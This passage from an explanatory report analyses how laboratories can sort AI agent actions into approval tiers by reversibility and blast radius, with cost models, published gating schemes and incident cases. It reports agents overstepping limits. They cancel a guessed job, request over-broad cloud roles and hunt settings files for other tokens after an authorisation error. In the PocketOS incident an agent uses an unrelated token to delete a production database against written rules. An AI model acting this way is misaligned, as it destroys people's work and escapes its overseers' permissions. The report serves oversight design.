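Finally, an effect can keep spreading until someone notices it. If one new training run a day starts from a shared dataset, an error in the dataset will have reached one model after a day and 21 after three weeks, along with whatever people have built on them. A change that makes an evaluation script crash may therefore do less harm than one that makes it report plausible but wrong scores, because people notice the crash at the next run. GuardedAct's 60-second simulation suits faults that soon show up as slow responses or errors, but it would miss most of the spread of an unnoticed research error.

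### Blast radius and severity

Severity is how bad the effect is for each person or thing it reaches. If an agent deletes the only copy of one doctoral student's measurements, the effect is narrow but grave, because the student could lose years of work even though nobody else may be harmed. An agent that changes the default colours of every chart in the laboratory affects hundreds of people, but the effect is trivial because they may only be mildly annoyed.

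Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, keep the two apart by adapting a formula from banking. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the money it would lose, times the amount owed at the time. Their version for AI agents is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Here blast radius corresponds to the amount at stake and excludes likelihood. GuardedAct's score already includes the probability that each service will be harmed, so a laboratory that used that score in this formula would have to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice.

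Multiplying the number of people affected by the time each person loses can also hide how unevenly the loss is spread. The total is 400 hours whether one researcher loses 400 hours of work or 2,000 people each lose 12 minutes. Most laboratories would regard the first case as worse, because 2,000 people can easily absorb a short delay, while one researcher may be unable to recover from losing months of work. Nagaraj and Lee don't rely on the average alone, since their model also limits extreme losses. Their numbers are illustrative, so the model helps organise the problem but doesn't provide a measured rate of harm.

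Some measures of blast radius deliberately exclude severity. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a "compositional blast radius" between two actions, based on how far apart their targets are in an organisation's hierarchy of resources and how sensitive those resources are. Two actions on the same resource have a blast radius of zero between them, even if one reads a file and the other deletes it. The paper warns that this is "not an operation-severity metric", and a gate that treated it as one could allow the deletion without approval.

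In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded flagged sessions on a single scale of "harm severity", from 0 for a fully reversible action inside the local workspace to 10 for irreversible harm to the whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A single score makes past sessions easy to compare, but it combines reversibility, reach and severity, so a reviewer who sees only a 7 can't tell whether a backup, a narrower command or a different target would have made the action safe.

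### Why agents misjudge it

An agent usually has to use names, instructions and whatever it has read so far to infer what depends on a file or job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists "honest mistakes" about blast radius among four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Its example is an agent that thinks a resource is only for testing when other people share it. A command to delete that resource would be correct if it were only for testing, so checking the command for errors would not reveal the problem.

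Anthropic's internal incident log includes a similar mistake about ownership. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated gate for Claude Code, is designed to block this, because the user may have meant a different job and the one the agent picked may have belonged to someone else. A scheduler normally records who started each job, so the agent could have checked the owner or asked the user instead of guessing.

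A single command can also affect far more than the agent's previous ones. In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the small units in which a cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the processors used to train models. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't say what the agent was trying to achieve, so the case is better evidence of how much one command can affect than of what the agent believed. The company also chose these examples to explain its own product, and they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

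Shang and colleagues tested more systematically whether agents are sensitive to how far their actions' effects reach. They took records of agents at work, changed one source of risk at a time and asked models for the next action. When the request could no longer be fulfilled safely, models acted unsafely in an average of 57 per cent of scenarios where the scale had been changed, compared with 38 per cent where the harmfulness of the action's direct output had been changed. This suggests that models handle scale badly.

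The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only 14 of the 78 cases (18 per cent) in which a model had acted safely in the original scenario became unsafe after the change in scale. Many of the other failures may have had causes that were already present. AI judges labelled the actions and agreed with people on 79 per cent of a sample of safety labels. The scenarios covered everyday tasks such as managing files and household devices, so a laboratory would have to run its own tests with clusters and datasets.

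### Reducing blast radius in advance

A laboratory can avoid some of these judgements by limiting what an agent can affect. If the agent that misidentified the job had been able to cancel only its own user's jobs, a wrong guess could not have harmed a colleague.

A credential, such as a password or access token, determines what its holder can read or change. An agent that studies shared datasets often needs permission only to read them and to write in its own folder, but it may ask for much more. Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked to set up read-only access to billing information, sought a cloud role with full control of the account, and auto mode detected the mismatch.

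*Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the principle to agents that delegate work. Each sub-agent receives no more access than the agent that created it, which limits the damage an attacker can do by taking it over. Restricting access interrupts research, because an agent stops whenever a task needs a permission that nobody foresaw. Narrow credentials also fail if the agent can find broader ones. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent that met an authorisation error started searching settings files for other tokens. A laboratory can contain a stolen credential by putting agents in separate cloud accounts, but according to the engineering blog KernelTalks, it then has more accounts to govern and pay for.

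A quota caps how much an agent can use or change. A limit of 20 cancelled jobs an hour would stop an agent from cancelling two thousand, but not from cancelling the wrong one. *Bounded Agents* proposes a quota on blast radius itself. Each resource has a rating between 0 and 1, and an agent may use only resources whose rating fits within its remaining budget. With a budget of 0.5, an agent that had used a script rated 0.46 would have 0.04 left, too little to use a notebook rated 0.05. Someone has to choose the ratings and the budget, and a low limit will also stop legitimate work, such as clearing up after a large experiment.

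**Isolated workspaces.** An agent can work on a copy of the data and code, in a part of the cluster that nobody else uses. Its mistakes then stay there unless someone transfers the results. But copies take up storage and go out of date. Anthropic describes this kind of isolation as safe but "high-maintenance", because people must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Dividing a cluster also limits the size of experiments. If a laboratory splits 800 GPUs into eight separate groups of 100, a runaway job can disrupt only one group, but nobody can run an experiment that needs 200 GPUs.

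A laboratory can stage the rollout of a changed evaluation script by giving it to one team before the others, much as AWS releases software to one cell or group of cells at a time. AWS's *Cell deployment* recommends returning to the old version at the first sign of failure. A staged rollout reduces harm only if the fault shows up during the trial, which takes time. Graphite, quoting an account of AWS's practice, reports that a typical release waits at least 12 hours after reaching its first region. Google also advises testing one change at a time, because overlapping trials make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. If agents propose dozens of changes to shared code a day, the changes will soon form a queue.

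A faulty change can be harder to detect in research than in a web service. Google can detect a bad release from failed requests, but a script that calculates the wrong score may run without an error. To check the script, the trial team would need to run the old and new versions on the same saved model outputs and explain any differences, which takes computing time and a researcher's attention. Until every team has the same version, two teams may also get different scores for the same model and mistake the difference for a research finding.

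## Turning the two criteria into tiers

Reversibility and blast radius describe what would happen if an action went wrong. To turn them into tiers, a laboratory has to decide how bad that outcome must be to justify a review, and how to combine the two scores into one decision.

### When a review pays for itself

The case for sorting actions by these criteria rests on five premises.

1. Some of an agent's proposed actions are wrong. The chance that a given action is wrong is *p*.
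2. A reviewer catches some wrong actions and misses others. The chance of catching one is *q*.
3. A wrong action that goes ahead causes a loss, *L*, which the laboratory avoids if the reviewer catches it.
4. Every review has a cost, *c*, even when the action was fine. It includes the reviewer's time, the agent's delay and any good work that the reviewer rejects by mistake.
5. *L* varies between actions far more than *p*, *q* and *c* do, and reversibility and blast radius give a usable estimate of it in advance.

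On average, then, a review saves *p* × *q* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, and each review costs $40. If a mistake would cost $50, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $50 = $0.90, far less than it costs. If a mistake would cost $200,000, a review saves an average of $3,600, or 90 times its cost. A review breaks even when a mistake would cost $40 / (0.02 × 0.9), or about $2,222.

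Blast radius is how much damage a mistake would do if nobody repaired it, and reversibility is how much of that damage a repair could remove. For a reversible action, *L* is the cost of the repair plus the cost of any damage done before it. Restoring the old version of an evaluation script might take $20 of someone's time. If other teams have already spent $5,000 on computing based on the wrong scores, *L* is $5,020, and the change was worth reviewing.

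Neither criterion measures *p* or *q*, which can greatly change the break-even loss. If a new agent gets 20 per cent of its actions wrong, the break-even loss falls to $222. If instead a tired reviewer catches only 10 per cent of errors, it rises to $20,000. The same action can therefore belong in different tiers depending on how often the agent errs and how many errors the reviewer catches, even though its reversibility and blast radius are the same.

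The argument for relying on *L* anyway is that it varies much more than the error rate. In the example, *L* varies by a factor of 4,000, whereas an error rate ranging from 0.5 to 20 per cent would vary by a factor of 40. These figures are invented, so a laboratory would have to check whether its own actions vary in the same way.

Another reason is that *p* can be impossible to measure, as Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*. A system can check afterwards whether an agent stayed within its budget, but not whether the agent did what the user meant, because feedback shows only what the user was willing to tolerate. They conclude that reversibility should mainly determine how confident a system must be before it acts. This is persuasive for misunderstandings, but less so for errors that a laboratory can count, such as cancelling the wrong job. A gate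 also needs an estimate of blast radius, because reversibility doesn't measure how much a loss matters.

### Waiting and learning

The review rule treats delay only as a drawback, but waiting sometimes brings information that changes the decision. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and, separately, Claude Henry analysed this for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. People can build on preserved land later, but they can't turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. If they may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. This holds even if they are not averse to risk.

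Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old dataset, which would save $10,000 in storage. There is a 5 per cent chance that a team will later need the data, in which case losing it would cost $100,000. Keeping the dataset for another month costs $1,000 and will reveal whether anyone needs it.

- Deleting now is worth $10,000 − 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000 on average.
- Waiting, and then deleting only if nobody needs the data, is worth 0.95 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $8,500.

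Waiting is better by $3,500, even though the deletion is 95 per cent likely to be harmless. With these costs, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing the deleted material later is above about 1.1 per cent.

The OECD explains that the argument for waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn all being present. If the laboratory already knew that nobody would need the data, waiting would waste $1,000. If it learned nothing during the month, waiting would be worth $4,000, less than deleting immediately. And if it could rebuild the dataset for $2,000, deleting now would be worth $9,900, so there would be no reason to wait.

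Economists measure this benefit in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) relates them to each other. Quasi-option value, which grew out of work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, is the value that learning adds if the laboratory keeps the data for now. In the example it is $4,500, the difference between $9,500 with the information and $5,000 without it, before subtracting the cost of waiting. The option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for business investments is the net gain from postponing the decision, which here is $3,500. An approval rule needs the net figure, because waiting can cost more than the information is worth.

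Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. In research, it often doesn't. A team may mention that it needs a dataset only when someone asks, so an agent that waits a month in silence may spend the $1,000 and learn nothing. It would learn more by sending a notice that names the dataset and the planned deletion date. In other cases the laboratory learns only by acting, such as by running a small training job to test an idea. For cheap experiments like this, the value of information is a reason to go ahead.

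### When delay does the damage

Waiting can also remove options. If the storage system is nearly full, keeping the old dataset for a month might carry a 30 per cent chance of crashing a training run worth $20,000. That adds an expected cost of $6,000, so waiting is worth only $2,500 and it is better to delete the dataset immediately. A long review can also outlast a processor reservation or a conference deadline.

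*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a clearer example from security, where a computer is sending out stolen data and every minute of delay in quarantining it helps the attacker. Ghanem's solution is for an accountable person to decide in advance which actions a machine may take at speed, and within what limits, and for people to audit the results afterwards. Every action in this "action envelope" must be reversible on a timescale that the organisation can tolerate, such as a block on network traffic that expires automatically. A research agent might similarly have standing permission to pause a job that is filling a shared disk, but not to cancel it.

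A gate that stops an agent halfway through a task can itself cause an irreversible loss. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, a personal assistant pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the letting agency's software then requires the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly flags this as excessive and ends the task, so the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or chosen to hand over the documents. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to present this choice to the user before it stops. The option-value argument supports this, because stopping doesn't always keep the more valuable options open.

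### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest way to combine the two criteria is a grid. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate that classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much damage they would do if wrong. One way to assign tiers to the four combinations is this:

| | Narrow blast radius | Wide blast radius |
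|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Run freely | Run and notify |
| **Hard to reverse** | Run and notify | Wait for approval |

Huang and Zhou's gate first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows whatever a rule permits, and sends everything else to a person, including actions nobody foresaw. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse classes block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier hard to maintain. Four cells are coarse, so an action just above both dividing lines has to wait while a nearly identical one just below them runs freely.

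Another approach is to score irreversibility and blast radius from 0 to 1 and use the higher score. This stops a low score on one criterion from hiding a high score on the other. The drawback is that losing worthless notes gets the highest possible score because the loss can't be undone.

GuardedAct, the system for repairing web applications whose blast-radius formula Cai and colleagues devised, multiplies the two criteria instead. It calculates a "rollback confidence" for each action:

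rollback confidence = 1 − (*B*/*B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B* is the action's blast radius, and *B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions the language model proposed for the same incident. The reversibility score *r* runs from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). Cai and colleagues set *r* for five types of action by studying 30 labelled recoveries. Rolling back a configuration scores 0.90, limiting the request rate 0.45, shifting traffic 0.30, draining a service 0.20 and restarting one 0.10. An action runs without review if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6.

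The name "rollback confidence" is misleading, because an action that nobody can roll back may still score highly. If *r* is 0 and *B*/*B*max is 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and the action runs.

The score also depends on what other actions the model proposes. If it proposes only one, *B* equals *B*max and the formula reduces to *r*. A restart then scores 0.10 and must wait for a person, however few services it affects. If the model also proposes an action with ten times the blast radius, the same restart scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 and runs at once. A laboratory could avoid this by using one fixed *B*max for all actions.

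Multiplication is still reasonable. The product *B* × (1 − *r*) is a rough estimate of *L*, and it is correctly small when only worthless notes would be lost. But the threshold of 0.6 is too low, because it allows any action whose estimated loss is up to 40 per cent of the worst candidate's. For example, the candidate with the largest blast radius might cost $200,000 if it could not be undone. An irreversible action with a tenth of that blast radius would then cost $20,000, which is nine times the break-even loss calculated above, and it would run without review. To match the review rule in this example, the threshold would have to be about 0.989.

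### GuardedAct's test results

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a benchmark social-network application. They introduced five kinds of fault, including an overloaded processor and a memory leak, and ran 100 trials of each. They measured collateral damage as the percentage of previously healthy services that got worse after the attempted repair.

| | Model acts directly | Model limited to five action types | GuardedAct |
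|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

GuardedAct reduced collateral damage from 25.6 to 5.2 per cent, a fall of 20.4 percentage points. Limiting the model to five types of action, without a simulation or a gate, achieved 11.4 of those points, more than half of the improvement. But removing the gate from the full system cut the recovery rate by 14 to 20 points, depending on the fault.

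The mean recovery time was only 1.8 seconds longer than when the model acted directly, although people had to review more than a third of the actions. Reviewers in a working laboratory would probably take minutes or hours, so these results are weak evidence of how much delays would matter there.

Cai and colleagues also varied the threshold. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the rate of harm from 12 per cent to below 2 per cent. But it also increased the share of actions sent to people from 5 to 80 per cent and reduced the recovery rate from 94 to 65 per cent. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, at which people review 28 to 50 per cent of actions. Reviewing that share is feasible for a team that repairs a few incidents a week, but not for a laboratory whose agents make a billion decisions a month.

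All this evidence comes from one benchmark with five faults that the researchers chose. Repeating each fault a hundred times shows that the result is stable for that fault, but not that it holds for others. The approach also hasn't been tested on the slow, silent errors that matter in research. Its scores for restarts and traffic shifts have no obvious equivalents for datasets and papers, so a laboratory would have to create its own.

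### Ten research actions under the three rules

The table below applies all three rules to the ten test cases. The scores are rough judgements about typical circumstances. They assume that the cancelled job may belong to a colleague, that the laboratory can rebuild the deleted dataset from raw material, and that nobody has another copy of the checkpoint. They count only immediate effects, and several would change if later effects were included. For example, scoring a model on a test set alters no stored data, but nobody can unlearn the result.

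The grid divides each criterion at 0.5. Under the worse-score rule, actions scoring below 0.3 run, those from 0.3 to 0.6 run with a notification, and those above 0.6 wait for approval. GuardedAct's rule has no notification tier. *B*max is set to the blast radius of submitting a preprint, the widest of the ten actions, so that GuardedAct's scores are comparable.

| Action | *r* | *B*/*B*max | Grid | Worse score | Rollback confidence |
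|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit a file in the agent's own branch | 1.0 | 0.05 | Run | 0.05: run | 1.00: run |
| 2. Launch a small training job | 0.8 | 0.05 | Run | 0.20: run | 0.99: run |
| 3. Cancel a job on a shared cluster | 0.3 | 0.3 | Notify | 0.70: wait | 0.79: run |
| 4. Delete an intermediate dataset | 0.7 | 0.4 | Run | 0.40: notify | 0.88: run |
| 5. Overwrite a checkpoint | 0.1 | 0.2 | Notify | 0.90: wait | 0.82: run |
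| 6. Change a shared evaluation script | 0.9 | 0.8 | Notify | 0.80: wait | 0.92: run |
| 7. Add examples to a shared training set | 0.7 | 0.9 | Notify | 0.90: wait | 0.73: run |
| 8. Score a model on a held-out test set | 1.0 | 0.1 | Run | 0.10: run | 1.00: run |
| 9. Post a code snippet on a public site | 0.0 | 0.1 | Notify | 1.00: wait | 0.90: run |
| 10. Submit a preprint | 0.0 | 1.0 | Wait | 1.00: wait | 0.00: wait |

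The rules agree on only four of the ten actions: editing a private file, launching a small job, scoring a model on the test set and submitting a preprint. GuardedAct's formula allows nine actions to run. The worse-score rule makes six wait for approval, and the grid makes one wait.

The rules disagree most about the code snippet. It gets a high rollback confidence because a few lines of code seem unlikely to affect many people. The grid lets the agent post it and then notify someone, but strangers may have copied the code by the time anyone reads the notification. A notification is useful when the person who receives it can still undo the action, so it suits a change to a shared script, which affects many people but is reversible. Someone should check an irreversible action beforehand, unless it would do so little harm that it can simply run. The grid should therefore put its two middle cells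 in different tiers.

The evaluation script has a rollback confidence, *r*, of 0.9 because anyone can restore the old text in a minute. But *r* doesn't account for the decisions people made based on wrong scores, which are much harder to reverse. Notifying the teams that use the script would be enough if they read the message and checked the change before their next evaluation. If they routinely ignore such messages, the worse-score rule is right to make the agent wait.

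Capture can resolve the rules' disagreement over the checkpoint. If the agent saves a verified copy before overwriting the file, *r* rises from 0.1 to about 0.95 and the worse score falls to 0.2, so all three rules let the action run. Keeping the copy for a week may well cost less than a $40 review. Capture doesn't help with the public snippet, and the evaluation script would still need approval under the worse-score rule because many people use it.

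GuardedAct's results would also change if *B*max came only from rival proposals, as Cai and colleagues define it. A research agent usually proposes one action at a time, so rollback confidence would equal *r*. Cancelling the job, overwriting the checkpoint and posting the snippet would then have to wait, along with the preprint. Changes to the shared script and training set would still run, because blast radius would no longer count.

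When the scores are rough guesses, the worse-score rule is the safest starting point, because an action still needs approval if one score is mistakenly low but the other is high enough to require it. Setting a minimum estimated loss, such as the $2,222 break-even figure, would keep trivial cases out of the queue. But if an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and 2 per cent of them have to wait, it sends 20 requests. With 30,000 agents, that is 600,000 requests a day, which would cost $24 million to review at $40 each. People can't review that many, so a laboratory would have to use automated gates and capture for most of them and keep human approval for a small remainder.

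### Published schemes

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEx* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Their software, an early system for agents, therefore let a language model act first and relied mainly on the user's ability to undo the result. When an action could not be undone, the software limited the possible damage by restricting the model's access, for example by letting it read emails but not send them.

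GoEx offered two kinds of undo for databases. With "versioning", the database held the change open until the user accepted it, which guaranteed a clean reversal but slowed the system. With "reversal", the language model wrote a second command to undo the first. GoEx tested the reversal by running both commands on a small mock database, then requested the user's final confirmation. This was more careful than trusting a label, although the model also created the mock database and could have left out a detail that affected the result.

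GoEx also confined the agent's file commands to one chosen directory, even though version control could undo them. If that directory held a shared evaluation script, the agent could still change it, and people would have to find the problem afterwards. GoEx's limits on access to outside services were basic. It looked for the name of a service in the user's request and released only the matching credentials.

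AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions are autonomous, medium-risk actions are "notify", and high-risk or irreversible actions are "approve". This is close to the worse-score rule, since either high risk or irreversibility is enough to require approval. The guidance doesn't define medium risk, so two teams could follow it and still put the same action in different tiers.

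AWS recommends automatically filtering out actions that break a policy, so that reviewers never see them. Each remaining request should include the proposed action, the agent's reasons, the likely impact and the history of the task. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to another reviewer or the system should fall back to a safe default. Someone has to choose that default separately for each kind of action, because doing nothing is safe when the agent is asking to post a preprint but not when it is asking to stop a job that is filling the disk.

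The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed list of twelve classes of action, graded by reversibility and consequence. The list begins with reading data (A1) and includes writing internal notes (A5), merging code (A6), communicating with outsiders (A7), moving money (A9) and changing access or infrastructure (A11). It ends with creating other agents or giving them credentials (A12), which can multiply the effects of all the other actions.

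Named classes are easy to connect to an organisation's existing permissions, but a single list can't show two criteria separately. External communication is "hard to reverse" and comes before bounded transactions, which are "partially reversible", so the order doesn't follow reversibility alone. Posting a code snippet and submitting a preprint would both fall into A7, despite their very different blast radii. Hsu and colleagues partly compensate for this by recording other facts about each agent, including how many people it may affect.

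They also identify two problems that scoring single actions would miss. First, several agents can together do something that none of them may do alone, for instance when one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Second, people may accept every request by reflex. If the logs show this, Hsu and colleagues move the system into a more autonomous class, regardless of its settings. In terms of the review rule, *q* has fallen close to zero, so the laboratory is carrying out reviews that catch almost nothing.

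Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a scheme much closer to research agents. PegasusAI Studio lets scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared clusters. Its approval rules depend mainly on where an action takes effect:

- The agent may read logs and documentation freely.
- It may edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories without asking.
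- It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to certain settings files there could give it more permissions.
- It must ask before submitting any workflow to the cluster, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Location is an easy substitute for blast radius to check, since software can read a file's path without a map of everything that depends on the file. It is less reliable as a substitute for reversibility. A user's own data directory might contain the only copy of a year's measurements, and the scheme permits edits there whether or not a backup exists. The scheme is also stricter about small training jobs than all three rules in the table, since these jobs would need approval like any other submission.

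An agent was helping to reconstruct images of a black hole when two runs failed. It found that some software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. The third run finished without failing less than an hour after the first had failed, and the user had typed only two prompts in the chat. Approval doesn't have to be slow when the user is present and understands the task. But the examples were chosen by the system's own team, and most users so far have been its developers and their collaborators. Thareja and colleagues haven't let any class of action that changes state outside the user's own directories run unattended, and say they would first need evidence that agents can carry it out reliably without correction.

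Ghanem's scheme for software security adds three criteria to reversibility and consequence. They supply most of what the two-criterion approach leaves out of the review rule:

- **Verifiability** is whether an independent check exists for the property that matters, such as a test or a mathematical proof. It mainly affects *q*.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. It affects *c*, because a late approval may be worthless.
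- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker could influence what the agent reads, or whether the action touches the models and checks themselves. It affects *p*.

An agent may act with full autonomy only if the action is quickly reversible, minor in its consequences, easy to verify and hard for an attacker to influence. Testing software for crashes in an isolated environment meets these conditions. An action that fails one of them may still run within limits approved in advance. A person must approve an action that is consequential or hard to reverse if there is time for an informed review. Some decisions are always made by people, including whether to change those limits or retrain a model that does the checking.

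Ghanem also shows that testing a reviewer on planted errors can overstate how well it works. He divides the share of the agent's own errors that the reviewer misses by the share it misses among errors someone else planted. Suppose the reviewer is a model that misses 10 per cent of planted errors but 30 per cent of the agent's, perhaps because both models learned from similar data. The ratio is 3, and the relevant *q* is 0.7 instead of 0.9.

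The extra criteria make the rule harder to apply. An urgent, reversible action with serious consequences and no independent check meets Ghanem's conditions both for running inside an envelope and for leaving the decision to a person, so whoever applies the rule must decide which takes precedence. Ghanem also leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low". A laboratory whose agents take thousands of routine actions a day might use reversibility and blast radius to find those with a large *L*, and apply the other three criteria only to them.

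### Easy rollback and carelessness

Several of these schemes give agents more freedom when someone can undo their actions. Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, warn that this could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. If rollback is easy to get, developers have less reason to build good oversight into their agents, and users have less reason to watch them. The people who run the rollback system then have to deal with the mistakes. Bhatia and Neuman describe how this might happen. Users dislike constant requests for confirmation, so a developer who knows that errors are easy to undo may let the agent guess more often.

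In the review rule, rollback lowers the loss *L*, but carelessness raises the error rate *p*. Suppose an undo feature cuts the loss from a mistake from $2,000 to $200. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the expected loss per action falls from $40 to $4. Carelessness would have to raise the error rate tenfold, to 20 per cent, to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, and the greater danger is that the carelessness spreads to actions the undo feature doesn't cover. If the error rate only doubles, to 4 per cent, for an irreversible action with a loss of $200,000, the expected loss rises from $4,000 to $8,000.

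People may also overestimate what an undo feature covers. Ding and colleagues distinguish between correcting a fact an agent has stored, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect that has already happened elsewhere, such as a payment. A researcher who has restored dozens of files with one click could easily assume that an "undo" button will also recall a message.

Nobody has yet shown that this happens with AI agents. Bhatia and Neuman call it a hypothesis they haven't measured, and note that researchers still dispute the comparable claim that drivers take more risks when their cars are safer. The possibility is reason enough to track error rates after introducing rollback, but not to forgo rollback.

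Chan and colleagues suggest charging users a premium or part of the cost of each rollback, as insurers do. Inside a laboratory, repeated jobs could count against the computing allowance of the team that launched the agent. Bhatia and Neuman propose a permanent record of every rollback, which would lower the reputation of the agent that caused it. They compare this with aviation, where safety programmes record near misses.

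Penalties could discourage people from using the undo feature or admitting that they had needed it. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that companies may avoid filing incident reports for fear of damaging their reputations, and note that aviation uses confidential reporting to reduce that fear. A laboratory could keep the record without penalties and use it to estimate *p* for each agent and type of action. An agent whose file edits people often reverse would then face more reviews, even though each edit is easy to undo.

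## Deleted datasets and overwritten checkpoints

The earlier scores for deleting an intermediate dataset (0.7, fairly reversible) and overwriting a checkpoint (0.1, almost irreversible) assumed that the laboratory could rebuild the dataset but had no other copy of the checkpoint. If the dataset's raw material is gone but the checkpoint is archived, the checkpoint is easier to recover. The tier for "delete" or "overwrite" therefore depends on whether another copy exists, how long it will last and whether anyone can make the object again.

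On one shared computing cluster, agents used `rm -f`, which deletes files without confirmation, 4.3 times as often as people did, according to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026). Many of those deletions were probably routine clean-up, so the figure doesn't measure damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined damage in 207 reported incidents and exploits. Writing to files accounted for 44 per cent of them, deletion for 39 per cent and leaked secrets for the rest. Among cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 23 per cent ended in total loss and 17 per cent in partial loss, such as work that the user hadn't yet committed to Git. People seldom report mistakes they fixed quickly, so the share of permanent losses among all mistakes is probably lower.

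### Whether anyone can make the object again

A file that a program produced from other files is usually the easiest to replace. An agent that deletes a filtered dataset can run the filter again if the laboratory still has the raw documents, the same version of the code and its settings. If the filter takes six hours on machines that cost $50 an hour, replacing the dataset costs $300. But if the filter used another company's language model to rate each document, and the company has since withdrawn it, the laboratory can only produce a similar dataset.

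A laboratory can often download data it bought again if the licence is still valid and the seller still offers the same version, but data it collected itself may be gone for good. A collection of web pages from last March includes pages that their owners have since changed or removed, and nobody can repeat a measurement of a past event.

Buying new human labels, such as graders' marks for a model's answers, only partly compensates for losing the old ones. A laboratory that paid $2 each for 20,000 marks can buy another set for $40,000, but the new graders will disagree with the old ones about borderline answers. Models will then get slightly different scores, which researchers can't compare directly with earlier results.

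Logs of a run that nobody can repeat are irreplaceable, even if they take up only a few megabytes. An example is the record of a session in which an agent did something dangerous once and never again. People also use such logs to find other mistakes, so deleting them can make unrelated faults harder to notice.

An agent may also be wrong about which copies are good. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer infrastructure, reports that some agents deleted one machine's live copy of a Cassandra database or wiped a machine to make it rejoin the others after a network fault. Cassandra keeps data on several machines, so a wiped machine can normally copy its share back. That works only if the other copies are complete and current, which is uncertain during a repair. Reviewers flagged three destructive file operations in logs from 515 trials, but they may not have checked every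 action, so this isn't a reliable rate.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

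The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage unit similar to a disk, at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This required an access token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete any volume in the account.

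The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway's API didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane hadn't known. His newest usable backup was three months old.

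PocketOS's project rules had told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's account of its own reasons may not be accurate, but the agent did send the deletion request despite the written rule. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

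Reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered all its data, but the later and better evidence indicates that it did. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed this to ABC News. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes the recent months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine says that PocketOS couldn't fully recover them. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

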